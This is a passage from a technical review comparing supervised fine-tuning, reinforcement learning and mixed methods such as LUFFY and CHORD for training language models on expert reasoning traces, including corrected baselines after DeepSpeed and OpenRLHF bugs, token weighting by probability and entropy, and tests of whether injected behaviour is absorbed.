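The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. A batch of long traces rarely fits into a GPU's memory, so the software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients, and updates the parameters once at the end. To save more memory, it can run the optimiser on the computer's main processor, which requires copying the gradients there. After a change in September 2024, DeepSpeed copied only the first micro-batch's gradients. If a batch had eight micro-batches, the update left out seven eighths of the examples, and no error message appeared.

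The other bug was in how OpenRLHF, a program built on DeepSpeed, averaged the loss. SFT should average over all the response tokens in a batch, but OpenRLHF averaged within each mini-batch and then took the mean of those averages. If one mini-batch has 1,000 response tokens and another has 8,000, each token in the smaller one counts eight times as much as each token in the larger. In effect, this gave tokens from short traces extra weight.

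Yan and colleagues trained their SFT baseline with OpenRLHF and DeepSpeed. They trained LUFFY with verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimiser bug weakened the baseline but not LUFFY. Early versions of verl also had the averaging bug, which Limozin and colleagues corrected when they reran LUFFY and ReLIFT.

To measure the damage, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each bug fixed in turn, three times per setting, and averaged five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro:

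| SFT software | Average |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl, as an independent check | 53.8 |

Two separately written programs produce matching results once the bugs are fixed, which is strong evidence that the fixes are correct. DeepSpeed's maintainers have since adopted the optimiser fix.

ReLIFT's published average on these six tests was 52.6, which is 4.3 points better than SFT alone with the bugs and slightly worse than SFT alone without them. Ma and colleagues trained their SFT baseline with a different program that can trigger the DeepSpeed bug, but they have not released the exact configuration. Lv and colleagues give few details about theirs, so it is an assumption that the bug was active in either baseline.

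The SFT scores that Yan and colleagues published average 44.4 on the six tests, about four points below what Limozin and colleagues got with both bugs present. Some difference in training or testing other than the bugs must account for that gap.

SRFT's baseline was also weak because Fu and colleagues trained it with one-tenth the learning rate and twice the batch size that the other teams used. When Limozin and colleagues copied those settings, SFT averaged 48.3, compared with 53.8 with the usual settings.

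### The corrected comparison

For the main comparison, Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by SFT for three passes over the 46,000 traces, then ran 500 steps of GRPO on the same problems. They repeated the whole procedure three times. The table shows averages for six mathematics benchmarks and for three tests of science and general knowledge:

| Method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
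| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| LUFFY, as published | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8 | 56.2 |
| Prefix-RFT, as published | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| HPT, as published | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| SRFT, as published | 53.2 | 62.5 |

SFT alone beats LUFFY in mathematics, and SFT followed by RL beats the best mixed method by 3.8 points. The LUFFY rerun seems to have scored too low, through bad luck or a small error, since reruns by Lv and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues scored 49.8 and 48.4. LUFFY's published score is fairer to use, and it is still 6.9 points below SFT followed by RL. The three repeats of SFT followed by RL varied by only about 0.3 points.

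The mixed methods compare more favorably outside mathematics. SRFT leads by 2.6 points, mostly because it scored 46.4 against 40.6 on GPQA, a difference of about a dozen of the test's 198 questions. The 860-step LUFFY run, which the comparison leaves out, also scored higher on these subjects, at 61.8. But SRFT's figures come only from its own paper. Lv and colleagues wrote their own version because the code was not public, and it scored 44.2 in mathematics and 36.8 on GPQA.

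After SFT alone, the model scored 24.6 on GPQA, about what guessing among four options would give. RL on mathematics problems then raised the score to 40.6. In the original experiments by Yan and colleagues, the model still scored 24.2 after SFT and RL, which looked like lasting damage from imitation. RL also reduced the wordiness the model had learned from the expert, shortening its solutions from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700.

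The objection that two stages take more computation does not hold for the short version, in which Limozin and colleagues raised the RL learning rate fivefold and stopped after 50 steps. They estimate computation from the number of parameters N and tokens D, counting 6ND operations for training on a text and 2ND for generating it. SFT plus 50 RL steps takes 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT. By the same formula, the full 500 steps bring the total to about 14 × 10¹⁹, roughly twice LUFFY's, so the short version's 55.6 is the better number for a comparison that accounts for computation.

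The SFT stage used a peak learning rate of 0.00005 and made about 2,200 updates, while LUFFY used 0.000001 and made 1,000. Even with identical token weights, SFT would have moved the policy much further towards the expert, so its advantage may not come only from giving unlikely tokens full weight. The weak SRFT baseline, whose main fault was a low learning rate, suggests that this difference matters. Nobody seems to have run LUFFY at a learning rate close to SFT's, which might help it learn more from the expert or make it unstable.

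### The dispute over Llama

Llama-3.1-8B saw much less mathematics in its original training than the Qwen models did, so it has more to gain from an expert. Yan and colleagues built two training sets for it, an easy set of 7,300 problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved within 2,000 tokens and a hard set of 25,400 that it solved within 4,000. Both on-policy RL and LUFFY learned on the easy set, but on the hard set on-policy RL collapsed while LUFFY's reward rose.

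The benchmark scores for Llama come from training on the easy set. LUFFY averaged 13.2, on-policy RL 9.6 and SFT 5.9. Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model scored 17.1.

When Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY on Llama, its training reward stayed nearly flat for 500 steps. RL after SFT started with a reward of about 60% and kept climbing. They compared scores on the five benchmarks that every paper had reported:

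| Method | Llama-3.1-8B average |
|---|---|
| SFT | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 43.7 |
| LUFFY, rerun | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 15.6 |
| SRFT, as published | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT, as published | 17.0 |
| HPT, as published | 21.5 |

The flat reward doesn't strictly contradict the rising one. The rerun appears to have used all 46,000 problems and a long prompt that asks for separate thinking and solution sections. Yan and colleagues used a short prompt because they found that Llama couldn't follow the long one. Limozin and colleagues found that Llama could follow it after proper SFT, but LUFFY starts without SFT. LUFFY may well do better under its original conditions, but it would not close the gap, because its published scores average only 15.8 on the same five benchmarks.

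The bugs can't be the main reason for the jump in the SFT score either. The SFT model that Yan and colleagues trained averages 7.1 on these benchmarks, and the corrected one averages 33.9, but on Qwen the bugs lowered the score by less than six points. The older SFT model learned from the same traces as LUFFY, which for Llama were 7,300 short ones. The corrected model learned from 46,000 traces of up to 8,000 tokens. The amount of data probably explains most of the difference, and training the corrected SFT model on the easy set would show whether it does.

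Still, the rerun of LUFFY apparently had all 46,000 traces as well and gained little from them. The arithmetic predicts roughly this result for a model that is weak at mathematics, because LUFFY gives little weight to very unlikely expert tokens and nearly all of the model's own rollouts fail. After SFT, many rollouts succeed. If every problem had a success rate of 60%, fewer than 2% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong. Real success rates vary between problems, so the true share is higher, but RL now has most of the signal it needs. The difference in learning rates applies to Llama too, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with token weights.

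### Why CHORD's results point the other way

Zhang, Xie and colleagues found that CHORD-φ, which holds unlikely expert tokens back, beat SFT followed by RL on every test. Their experiment differs from the corrected comparison in almost every respect:

| | Limozin and colleagues | Zhang, Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Expert traces | 46,000 | 5,000 |
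| RL problems | the same 46,000 | 20,000 others |
| SFT stage | three passes, settings from earlier papers | best checkpoint from a search |
| Best mixed method in mathematics | 3.8 points behind on average | 0.9 to 4.1 points ahead |

An instruction-tuned starting model favours a gentler method, and so does training on only 5,000 traces, which give the model less to relearn from. But the search should have favoured the SFT baseline, because the team picked the checkpoint by its test score. Limozin and colleagues did not rerun CHORD, but they list it among the methods whose SFT baselines may need checking.

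The two studies agree that SFT followed by RL beats LUFFY. In the experiments by Zhang, Xie and colleagues, applying RL to the best SFT model gave higher scores than LUFFY on all three mathematics tests and on MMLU-Pro. It is still unknown whether another mixed method can beat well-run SFT followed by RL. The best candidate is CHORD on an instruction-tuned model with few traces.

Their results also show that it is hard to choose when to stop SFT. On AMC, one pass over the traces followed by RL scored 52.5, hardly better than RL alone at 52.1, while the best SFT checkpoint followed by RL reached 58.4. On tool calling, the lighter SFT gave the better final result, 77.2 against 76.1.

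### After the correction

Later work has mostly accepted the correction and looked for weaknesses in the two-stage method. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) agrees that the method is a strong baseline when carefully controlled. But it finds that a fully trained SFT model can lose plasticity, the capacity to keep learning, after which RL improves it very little. The best SFT score is therefore a poor guide to when to start RL. The paper also proposes a way to restore plasticity, and reports that it works on mathematics and agent tasks.

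*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that every recipe with a separate SFT stage lost 5 to 8 percentage points on general, non-mathematical tests. Running an SFT update and an RL update in parallel from the same parameters avoided the loss. This method also did well when the model had many attempts at each problem, but its success rate on a single attempt was lower than with RL or SFT alone. The choice of method may therefore depend on how many attempts the model will get.

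Other evidence suggests that supervised training can achieve more than people assumed. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that SFT can generalise better than RL when its data are well mixed and both methods use the same number of rollouts. The paper attributes SFT's advantage to data that cover rarer ways of solving a problem.

Limozin and colleagues acknowledge that they reran LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each and took the results for the other mixed methods from the original papers. They also acknowledge testing only two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and training only on mathematics. The gaps are large enough that single runs are a small worry, but the methods could rank differently on programming, agent tasks or much bigger models.

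They also never tried mixed-policy training on top of a good SFT model. This is the most interesting gap, because during RL after SFT the model still learns nothing from problems on which every rollout fails. ReLIFT and HPT use expert traces on exactly those problems. After SFT, there should be fewer such problems, and each trace should contain fewer tokens that the model considers very unlikely. Hou and colleagues already use roughly this approach to teach a model new facts.

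## Which unlikely tokens carry the lesson

Amplifiers and restrainers agree that plain ratios mostly reinforce what the policy already knows. They disagree about the rest of the expert trace, which amplifiers regard as skill the policy lacks and restrainers regard largely as the expert's manner of writing. The effective weights show how far apart the methods are:

| Probability of the expert's token | SFT | Plain ratio | LUFFY | CHORD-φ |
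|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0098 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.082 | 0.0098 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.069 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

LUFFY and CHORD differ mainly on tokens with probabilities between 0.001 and 0.1. The gap is widest at a probability of about 0.06, where LUFFY's weight is 0.22 and CHORD's is 0.05. Below 0.001, LUFFY's weight is still about ten times CHORD's, but both are so small that the policy learns almost nothing from these tokens. If these tokens matter, the policy will learn them only from a method that weights them nearly as heavily as SFT does.

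Other settings scale these weights. CHORD multiplies its weight by a loss coefficient of 0.1, and LUFFY multiplies its weight by the advantage, which is at most 0.875. For a token with probability 0.01, these multipliers can widen the gap between the two weights from a factor of 8 to about 70. The learning rate then determines how far the policy moves. Zhang, Xie and colleagues tuned theirs between 0.000001 and 0.00001, while the learning rate for SFT in the comparison by Limozin and colleagues peaked at 0.00005.

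The unlikely tokens' share of the total push also depends on how many tokens there are at each probability. Suppose an expert trace has 3,000 tokens with probability 0.9 and 40 with probability 0.001. The 40 unlikely tokens get 12% of the total push under SFT, 1.4% under LUFFY, 0.15% under CHORD and 0.015% under the plain ratio. CHORD still gives them ten times the share that the plain ratio does, because it cuts the weight of the likely tokens to a tenth.

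### Interference between tokens

The best-known evidence for limiting the influence of unlikely tokens comes from training a model on its own rollouts. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They sorted the tokens into four probability bands and updated a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on one band at a time. Training only on tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than training only on those likely tokens did.

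An ordinary update should make every token from a successful rollout more likely, but slightly fewer than half of those with a probability above 0.75 became more likely. This happens because all tokens share parameters and the unlikely ones have larger gradients.

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. One multiplies each token's advantage by αp + 1 − α, where p is the token's probability. With α = 0.3, a very unlikely token keeps about 70% of its weight. The other, called Lopti, updates the policy on tokens with probability below 0.5 first and then on the rest, so that the second update can correct damage done by the first. On the puzzles, the remedies improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance by 35.9% and 38.5%, respectively, over plain GRPO. In mathematics they added only about one point. Reversing Lopti's order made the results worse than plain GRPO, and training eventually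 collapsed.

These results support much milder limits on unlikely tokens than CHORD's. At a probability of 0.001, CHORD gives a token a thousandth of its SFT weight, while the first remedy removes less than a third of the weight and Lopti removes none. The harm came from side effects on other tokens, so training on the unlikely tokens may still be useful.

### Forking tokens

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) selects tokens by entropy instead. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is at a position in the text, so it depends on the probabilities of all possible next tokens and not on which one follows. In about a million tokens written by Qwen3-8B, more than half of the positions had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. The most uncertain positions typically held words such as "wait", "however", "suppose" and "because", while the least uncertain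 held word endings and fragments of formulas or code. The paper calls tokens at the uncertain positions forking tokens, because the choice there often decides which way the reasoning goes.

They then ran RL using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 70.7 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.6 when trained on all tokens. The gain was 3.0 points with 14 billion parameters and 0.5 with 8 billion. Training on the other 80% of tokens lowered performance substantially.

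A good score from training on a small subset of tokens doesn't show that those tokens are special. *Not all tokens are needed (NAT)* (2026) reports that GRPO can match its usual performance with as few as half the tokens in the update, and the paper's selection methods include uniform random sampling. NAT divides each selected token's gradient by the probability of selecting it, which keeps the average gradient unchanged. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) finds that supervision on a single token per trace can bring out reasoning. The poor results from training on the low-entropy 80% of tokens are therefore better evidence that forking tokens matter than the good results from training on the top 20%.

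The word alone is also not enough to tell whether a token is useful. "Suppose" and "assume" are forking tokens in mathematics, but Yang and colleagues found that words of assumption were associated with lower rewards on their logic puzzles, while words of analysis and causal words were associated with higher ones.

### The dominance reversal

An unlikely token in a rollout usually comes from an uncertain position, so the advice to train on forking tokens seems to contradict the advice to restrain unlikely ones. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* attributes the conflict to how often each team reused its rollouts. Yang and colleagues made 2 updates per batch, and Wang, Yu and colleagues made 16.

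Unlikely tokens dominate the gradient after a few updates, but after many updates, clipping causes likely tokens to contribute more. In the paper's model, the average gradient contribution from tokens of probability p after a few updates is proportional to (1 − p)³. One factor of 1 − p is the usual gradient on the logit, and the other two come from the variance of the importance ratio. A token at 0.1 would contribute 729 times as much as one at 0.9. This calculation assumes that tokens become more likely exactly in step with their advantage, and that this link is equally strong at every probability.

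In the paper's measurements, tokens with probability below 0.2 produced a gradient about four times as large as that of the full set, while tokens above 0.8 produced one half as large. A subset's gradient can be larger than the full set's when the other tokens dilute the average or have gradients that point in other directions. High-entropy tokens produced a gradient 3.4 times as large as the full one, but the unlikely tokens' gradient was better aligned with the full gradient. Most clipped tokens had low probability and low entropy, so selecting high-entropy tokens mainly avoids tokens that clipping would remove anyway.

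The paper also tested the rival rules with 2 and 16 updates per batch. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and on questions about tables:

| Tokens used | Mathematics, 2 updates | Mathematics, 16 updates | Tables, 2 updates | Tables, 16 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with DAPO | 38.7 | 36.0 | 68.4 | 65.8 |
| All, with unlikely ones restrained | 33.4 | 26.5 | 68.9 | 66.6 |
| Top 20% by entropy | 35.4 | 35.0 | 64.3 | 61.8 |
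| Bottom 80% by entropy | 35.6 | 30.1 | 67.0 | 65.1 |

Entropy selection won in mathematics with both 2 and 16 updates, and restraint won on tables with both. The number of updates therefore doesn't explain the whole conflict, because restraint would then have won with 2 and entropy selection with 16. Across the paper's four combinations of model and task, the order changed with the number of updates only once, with margins of half a point or less. The number of updates clearly matters, since going from 2 to 16 lowered restraint's score in mathematics by seven points and entropy selection's by less than one. But the task seems to matter more for which rule is better, and in mathematics neither rule beat DAPO applied to all tokens.

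The paper's own method keeps all tokens and widens the clipping band for groups of tokens whose ratios vary most, which are usually the unlikely ones. It scored 39.9 and 38.7 in mathematics, which suggests that unlikely tokens carry useful signal when clipping doesn't remove them.

The reversal depends on clipping, and neither LUFFY nor CHORD clips expert tokens, so it does not carry over directly to expert traces. In both methods, the weights in the first table determine which expert tokens dominate, however many updates the trainer makes.

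### Unsure, or sure of something else

Expert traces also contain unlikely tokens at positions where the policy gives almost all the probability to one other token. The policy's own rollouts rarely contain these, because it seldom samples anything else at such positions, but an expert may write them often. Low probability alone doesn't identify them. If the policy gives the expert's token a probability of 0.001, it may put the remaining 0.999 on one other token or spread it over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the entropy at that position can be anything from 0.008 to 11.9 nats.

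Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call these tokens confident conflicts. In their example, the policy confidently predicts "ball" where the training text has "truncated icosahedron". They masked the tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy during SFT. This almost eliminated the usual loss of general ability, but it also made learning of the target subject ineffective. The masked tokens apparently included both the source of that loss and part of what the model needed to learn.

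Their alternative multiplies each token's SFT loss by the entropy at its position, scaled to run from 0 to 1. An expert token at 0.001 then gets a weight of about 0.003 if the policy is sure of another token, and 0.5 if the entropy is 1.5. They compared this with ordinary SFT and with DFT, which weights each token by its probability. The scores are averages over three runs:

| Training | Qwen3-4B, maths | Qwen3-4B, general | Qwen2.5-32B, maths | Qwen2.5-32B, general | GLM4-9B, maths | GLM4-9B, general |
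|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 81.1 | 43.8 | 84.8 | 34.5 | 76.6 |
| SFT | 69.4 | 76.5 | 66.5 | 81.6 | 40.1 | 70.6 |
| DFT | 63.5 | 78.1 | 55.3 | 80.7 | 36.4 | 68.2 |
| Entropy weight | 69.3 | 80.1 | 65.5 | 83.7 | 39.4 | 72.7 |

The entropy weight kept nearly all of SFT's gain in mathematics and reduced the loss in general performance on every model. DFT did worse on both, which is good evidence that entropy separates useful tokens from harmful ones better than probability does.

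The same table casts doubt on the claim that confident conflicts are the main cause of forgetting. DFT already suppresses these conflicts, because it gives almost no weight to a token with probability 0.001. Yet it lost more general ability than SFT on two of the three models, so something else in the training must cause part of the loss.

Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to the size of the gradient, which they say is very large when the policy is confident and smaller when it is uncertain. But a bound derived by Yang and colleagues allows only a small difference in size. For a token with probability p, the size of the gradient at the logits is between about 1 and 1.41 times 1 − p, so for a given p, entropy can change it by at most 41%. The gradient's direction can differ far more. When the policy is sure of one other token, the whole downward push falls on that token, whereas at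 an uncertain position it spreads over many.

An entropy weight can also suppress a new behavior that training is meant to add. A policy that always stops after its first answer may put nearly all its probability on the token that ends the solution. If the expert instead writes "Wait" there and checks the result, the policy's low entropy at that position gives "Wait" a weight near zero, so the policy learns little about starting a check.

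### CHORD's other weights

Zhang, Xie and colleagues compared several weights on the SFT loss in their mixed training, so their experiment tests expert tokens directly. For mathematics, they trained for 400 steps with 16 rollouts per problem:

| Weight on the SFT loss | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tool calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 55.0 | 12.6 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| p(1 − p), as in CHORD-φ | 59.7 | 14.0 | 14.2 | 78.5 |
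| 1 for the top 5% by entropy, 0 for the rest | 58.8 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 77.8 |
| Proportional to entropy | 52.5 | 15.0 | 9.2 | 78.0 |
| p, with clipping above 0.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 75.9 |
| (1 − p) to a power (focal loss) | 34.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 73.4 |

Training on the top 5% of tokens by entropy averages 29.9 on the three mathematics tests and CHORD-φ averages 29.3, a difference too small to rank them. However, they treat unlikely tokens differently. At an uncertain position, the entropy rule gives the expert's token full SFT weight even if its probability is 0.001, while CHORD-φ gives it almost no weight.

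Focal loss gives nearly full weight to unlikely tokens wherever they occur, and the model trained with it scored below the 43.8 on AMC that the untrained model reached in the main experiments. Together with the result for the top 5%, this suggests that learning unlikely tokens at full strength does the most harm where the policy is confident. But focal loss also trains on many more tokens, so the total amount of imitation may explain part of the difference.

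The focal loss result is weaker evidence about LUFFY because the two methods weight unlikely tokens differently. At a probability of 0.001, focal loss weights a token about a hundred times as heavily as LUFFY does, and this weight does not shrink when the policy starts to succeed.

*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) takes the opposite approach to uncertain positions. It leaves tokens with high entropy and high KL divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) out of SFT, so that the policy can still sample alternatives during later RL. The CHORD experiment trains on rollouts alongside SFT, which may also preserve those alternatives. Whether to imitate the expert at uncertain positions could therefore depend on whether SFT happens before RL or alongside it.

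### How much the policy already knows

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing so far to a direct test by token probability. During SFT on written mathematics solutions, they left out every token the policy gave a probability below 0.2, which removes the whole range where LUFFY and CHORD differ most. Compared with ordinary SFT, the average score across five benchmarks rose from 22.7 to 38.2 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 6.5 to 10.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Two other models also improved.

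The effect of weighting tokens by probability depended on the subject. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the tokens of the mathematics solutions an average probability of 0.81. In medical reasoning the average was about 0.5, and the weighting did no better or worse than ordinary SFT. In puzzles with words drawn in large letters made of text characters, the average was about 0.01, and ordinary SFT was clearly better. This is unsurprising, since a rule that favours likely tokens has few to favour when nearly every token is unlikely.

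This favours giving unlikely tokens less weight in subjects where the policy is already strong and more weight in subjects where it is weak. But these models had no RL afterwards, and in the logic-puzzle experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, SFT on likely tokens alone gave the best score before RL and the worst after it.

### Skill and manner in the same trace

A policy can apparently benefit from an expert's traces without copying most of their length, which suggests that much of a trace is style. In experiments by Zhang, Xie and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's mathematics solutions averaged 6,132 tokens, while the untrained policy's averaged 659. After training with CHORD-μ, which applies no token weight, the policy's solutions averaged 6,081 tokens. With CHORD-φ, which does weight tokens, they averaged 2,444, and the policy scored slightly higher on two of the three mathematics tests.

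The same training can transfer both filler words and words about checking work. Jiang and colleagues read solutions by models trained with several methods and found that the LUFFY model's solutions often copied the expert's "wait" and "okay". They also contained "verify", which the base model's solutions did not. Training with QuestA, which gives the model the first half of an expert trace as a hint, did not produce "verify". Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because experts usually check their work near the end. A few example solutions cannot establish how common this is, and a model can write "verify" without checking anything.

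### A masking test

An experiment could separate these explanations by classifying expert tokens by probability and role. The trainer would record the untrained policy's probability for every token in the traces and divide the tokens into bands, with boundaries at, for example, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Annotators who cannot see the probabilities would mark each token as part of a reasoning step or as a turn of phrase. For ambiguous words such as "wait", the trainer could substitute the policy's most likely token, let the policy finish the solution, and see whether it succeeds less often.

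The trainer would then repeat the training, masking one group at a time. Masked tokens would stay in the text as context but not count toward the loss. The remaining expert tokens would need loss weights close to those in SFT, because masking tokens with probabilities below 0.001 would change almost nothing under LUFFY or CHORD. Each run would also need a control that masks the same number of random tokens, because training on random subsets can work well. The main measure would be success on new problems without guidance, before and after RL, and a general test would check for forgetting.

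Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Li and colleagues masked tokens by probability, and Diao and colleagues masked them by probability and entropy together. Lee and colleagues came closest to testing whether a token's role matters. They restored the gradient that clipping had removed from important words, and this helped more than restoring it for random words.

If masking unlikely reasoning steps lowers success but masking unlikely phrases does not, both camps are partly right, and weights should not depend on probability alone. If masking either group does not lower success, those who favor restraining unlikely tokens have the better case. However, masking one group may have little effect because the trace teaches the same habit elsewhere, so the trainer should also train on each group alone.

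## Whether the injected behaviour is absorbed

An expert trace has done its job if the policy later does by itself what the expert did. This is absorption: the policy produces the injected behaviour without guidance, on problems outside its training data. Papers on expert traces often infer it from one of four changes:

- the policy gives the expert's tokens a higher probability
- its solutions look more like the expert's
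- its scores rise
- it solves unseen problems, without help, that it could not solve before

These changes don't always occur together. A policy may give every next token of an expert solution a high probability and still never begin such a solution. Pang and He's method made a model's questions overlap more with human ones, yet the model gave unseen human questions a much lower probability. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, a policy learned to solve a hard problem but dropped the theorem that its guidance mentioned. RL also raises scores without an expert. Only new success on unseen problems shows full absorption, and even then someone should check that the solutions use the expert's behaviour.

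### Overlap and length

Yan and colleagues used BLEU, an overlap measure, to compare their models' solutions with DeepSeek-R1's on 1,000 held-out samples. The SFT model scored 57.5, LUFFY 44.8 and on-policy training 8.8, which puts LUFFY about three quarters of the way from on-policy training to SFT. The LUFFY model wrote its solutions without help, so its score is good evidence that it did not simply ignore the expert traces during training. The score doesn't show whether the overlap is in the reasoning or the phrasing.

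Length may explain part of the gap, because on-policy training probably produced much shorter solutions than DeepSeek-R1's. BLEU normally multiplies the score of a text shorter than its reference by exp(1 − r/c), where r is the reference's length and c the text's. A solution half as long as DeepSeek-R1's can therefore score at most 37, and one a third as long at most 14, even if every phrase matches. It is also hard to say how close a score of 57.5 is to the expert's own level without knowing how much two DeepSeek-R1 solutions to the same problem overlap.

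On the six mathematics benchmarks, the SFT model's solutions averaged 4,646 tokens and LUFFY's 2,832. Yan and colleagues conclude that LUFFY learns useful patterns while SFT imitates surface features. But the SFT model's wrong answers were often especially long, and on one geometry problem its solution ran past 8,192 tokens and broke down into repeated fragments of words. Such failures raise the average length without making the model more like the expert. The SFT model was also trained with the software that had the two bugs, so one trained without them might behave differently.

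Zhang, Xie and colleagues report lengths for mathematics and tool calling, which makes it easier to see how little length says about skill:

| Training | Tokens, mathematics | AMC | Tokens, tools | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert data | 6,132 | – | 315 | – |
| None | 659 | 43.8 | 147 | 46.2 |
| SFT, one epoch | 9,966 | 42.5 | 259 | 34.0 |
| SFT, one epoch, then RL | 1,322 | 52.5 | 119 | 77.2 |
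| Best SFT | 8,442 | 55.9 | 527 | 69.8 |
| Best SFT, then RL | 4,830 | 58.4 | 489 | 76.1 |
| RL only | 1,423 | 52.1 | 118 | 77.1 |
| CHORD-μ | 6,081 | 60.8 | 197 | 77.6 |
| CHORD-φ | 2,444 | 62.5 | 120 | 78.5 |

One epoch of SFT made the policy wordier than the expert and slightly worse at AMC problems, so a policy can learn to write at length like the expert without gaining its skill. CHORD-φ made the policy better at AMC problems while keeping its responses shorter than the expert's.

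Zhang, Xie and colleagues think CHORD-φ absorbs the expert's patterns selectively, because its solutions became longer in mathematics and shorter in tool calling. However, RL alone also lengthened the mathematics solutions and shortened the tool calls, so the reward may account for much of both changes. In tool calling, CHORD-φ scored 1.4 points higher than RL alone with calls of about the same length, so length doesn't show what it learned from the expert there.

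### Several attempts at each problem

Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems that a policy solves at least once in k attempts, which helps separate greater reliability from new ability. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 10% to 40%. The gain is 30 points with one attempt but only about 3 with 32 attempts, because the old policy already nearly always succeeded at least once in 32. If the success rate instead rises from zero to 10%, the gain is 10 points with one attempt and about 97 with 32.

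In Yan and colleagues' temperature test, LUFFY and the on-policy model both reached a higher pass@8 on AIME 2024 and AMC problems as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1.0. The SFT model did about as well as LUFFY at 0.1 but got worse at higher temperatures, which Yan and colleagues take as a sign that SFT memorises reasoning patterns.

LUFFY evidently kept some variety in its solutions despite learning from a single expert trace per problem. But the on-policy model, which had no expert, improved in the same way, so a rising curve is not evidence of absorption. The SFT model's decline is also ambiguous, because RL makes a policy more certain of its tokens, which may reduce random errors in long solutions at high temperature. A fairer comparison would include a model trained with SFT and then RL.

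*Replay, Don't Resample* (November 2026) trains a policy on stored traces from RL-trained experts. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, the policy led ordinary GRPO by 9.8 points with one attempt but by only 1.4 with 32. On database queries, a lead of 2.7 points disappeared with four attempts. Most of the advantage therefore seems to be greater reliability on problems that the GRPO policy could also solve. The policies solved nearly 90% of the competition problems within 32 attempts, which also left less room for a lead.

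Guide, the method that gives hints after all attempts at a problem fail, shows the opposite pattern. Without hints at test time, its lead over GRPO grew from 1.7 points with one attempt to 3.1 with 16, as one would expect if the hints had taught the policy to solve new problems. But about three quarters of the 3.1-point lead comes from AIME 2025, where Guide solved 14 of the 30 problems and GRPO solved 9. On AIME 2024, Guide solved one problem fewer than GRPO.

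### Answers the policy could already reach

Nath and colleagues separated old ability from new more directly, in a study of plain RL that they ran before developing Guide. They trained five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with GRPO for 256 steps on mathematics, science and programming. They then looked at the test problems that a model, given one attempt at temperature 0, got wrong before training and right afterwards.

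They counted the improvement on each of these problems as self-distillation if the untrained model had found the right answer in any of 16 attempts at temperature 1, and as capability gain otherwise. Self-distillation made up most of the progress at every model size. Every model also learned to solve some problems it had failed in all 16 attempts, and the smallest model gained the most in relative terms.

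The smallest model initially failed 3,195 problems and the largest 1,532, and each learned to solve about a quarter of the problems it had failed. Nath and colleagues conclude that stronger models need harder problems to keep improving.

The cut-off at 16 attempts misclassifies some problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it fails all 16 attempts with a probability of 85%, so its later success usually counts as capability gain even though it could already solve the problem occasionally. GPQA, one of the ten test sets, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing finds the right answer at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. Success on these questions therefore nearly always counts as self-distillation, even if the model has learned something new.

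These results support the main reason for using an expert, which is that RL on a model's own attempts adds few new solutions. They don't show that an expert does better, because these runs had no guidance. Nath and colleagues also found that hints helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B solve problems it had failed in every attempt without them, but the hints were in the prompt at the time. Applying the same split to policies trained with Guide, LUFFY, and SFT followed by RL would show which adds new solutions, if the comparison used far more than 16 attempts.

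### Facts that the policy did not know

New facts make a cleaner test than mathematics, because researchers can check that the model hasn't already learned them. Hou and colleagues built two collections of articles for this test. BLANK has 776 articles on subjects that the model Qwen3-4B had not learned about, and COUNTER has 252 rewritten to contradict what it had learned. In one COUNTER article, a video game comes out in 2034 as the sequel to a game from 2029.

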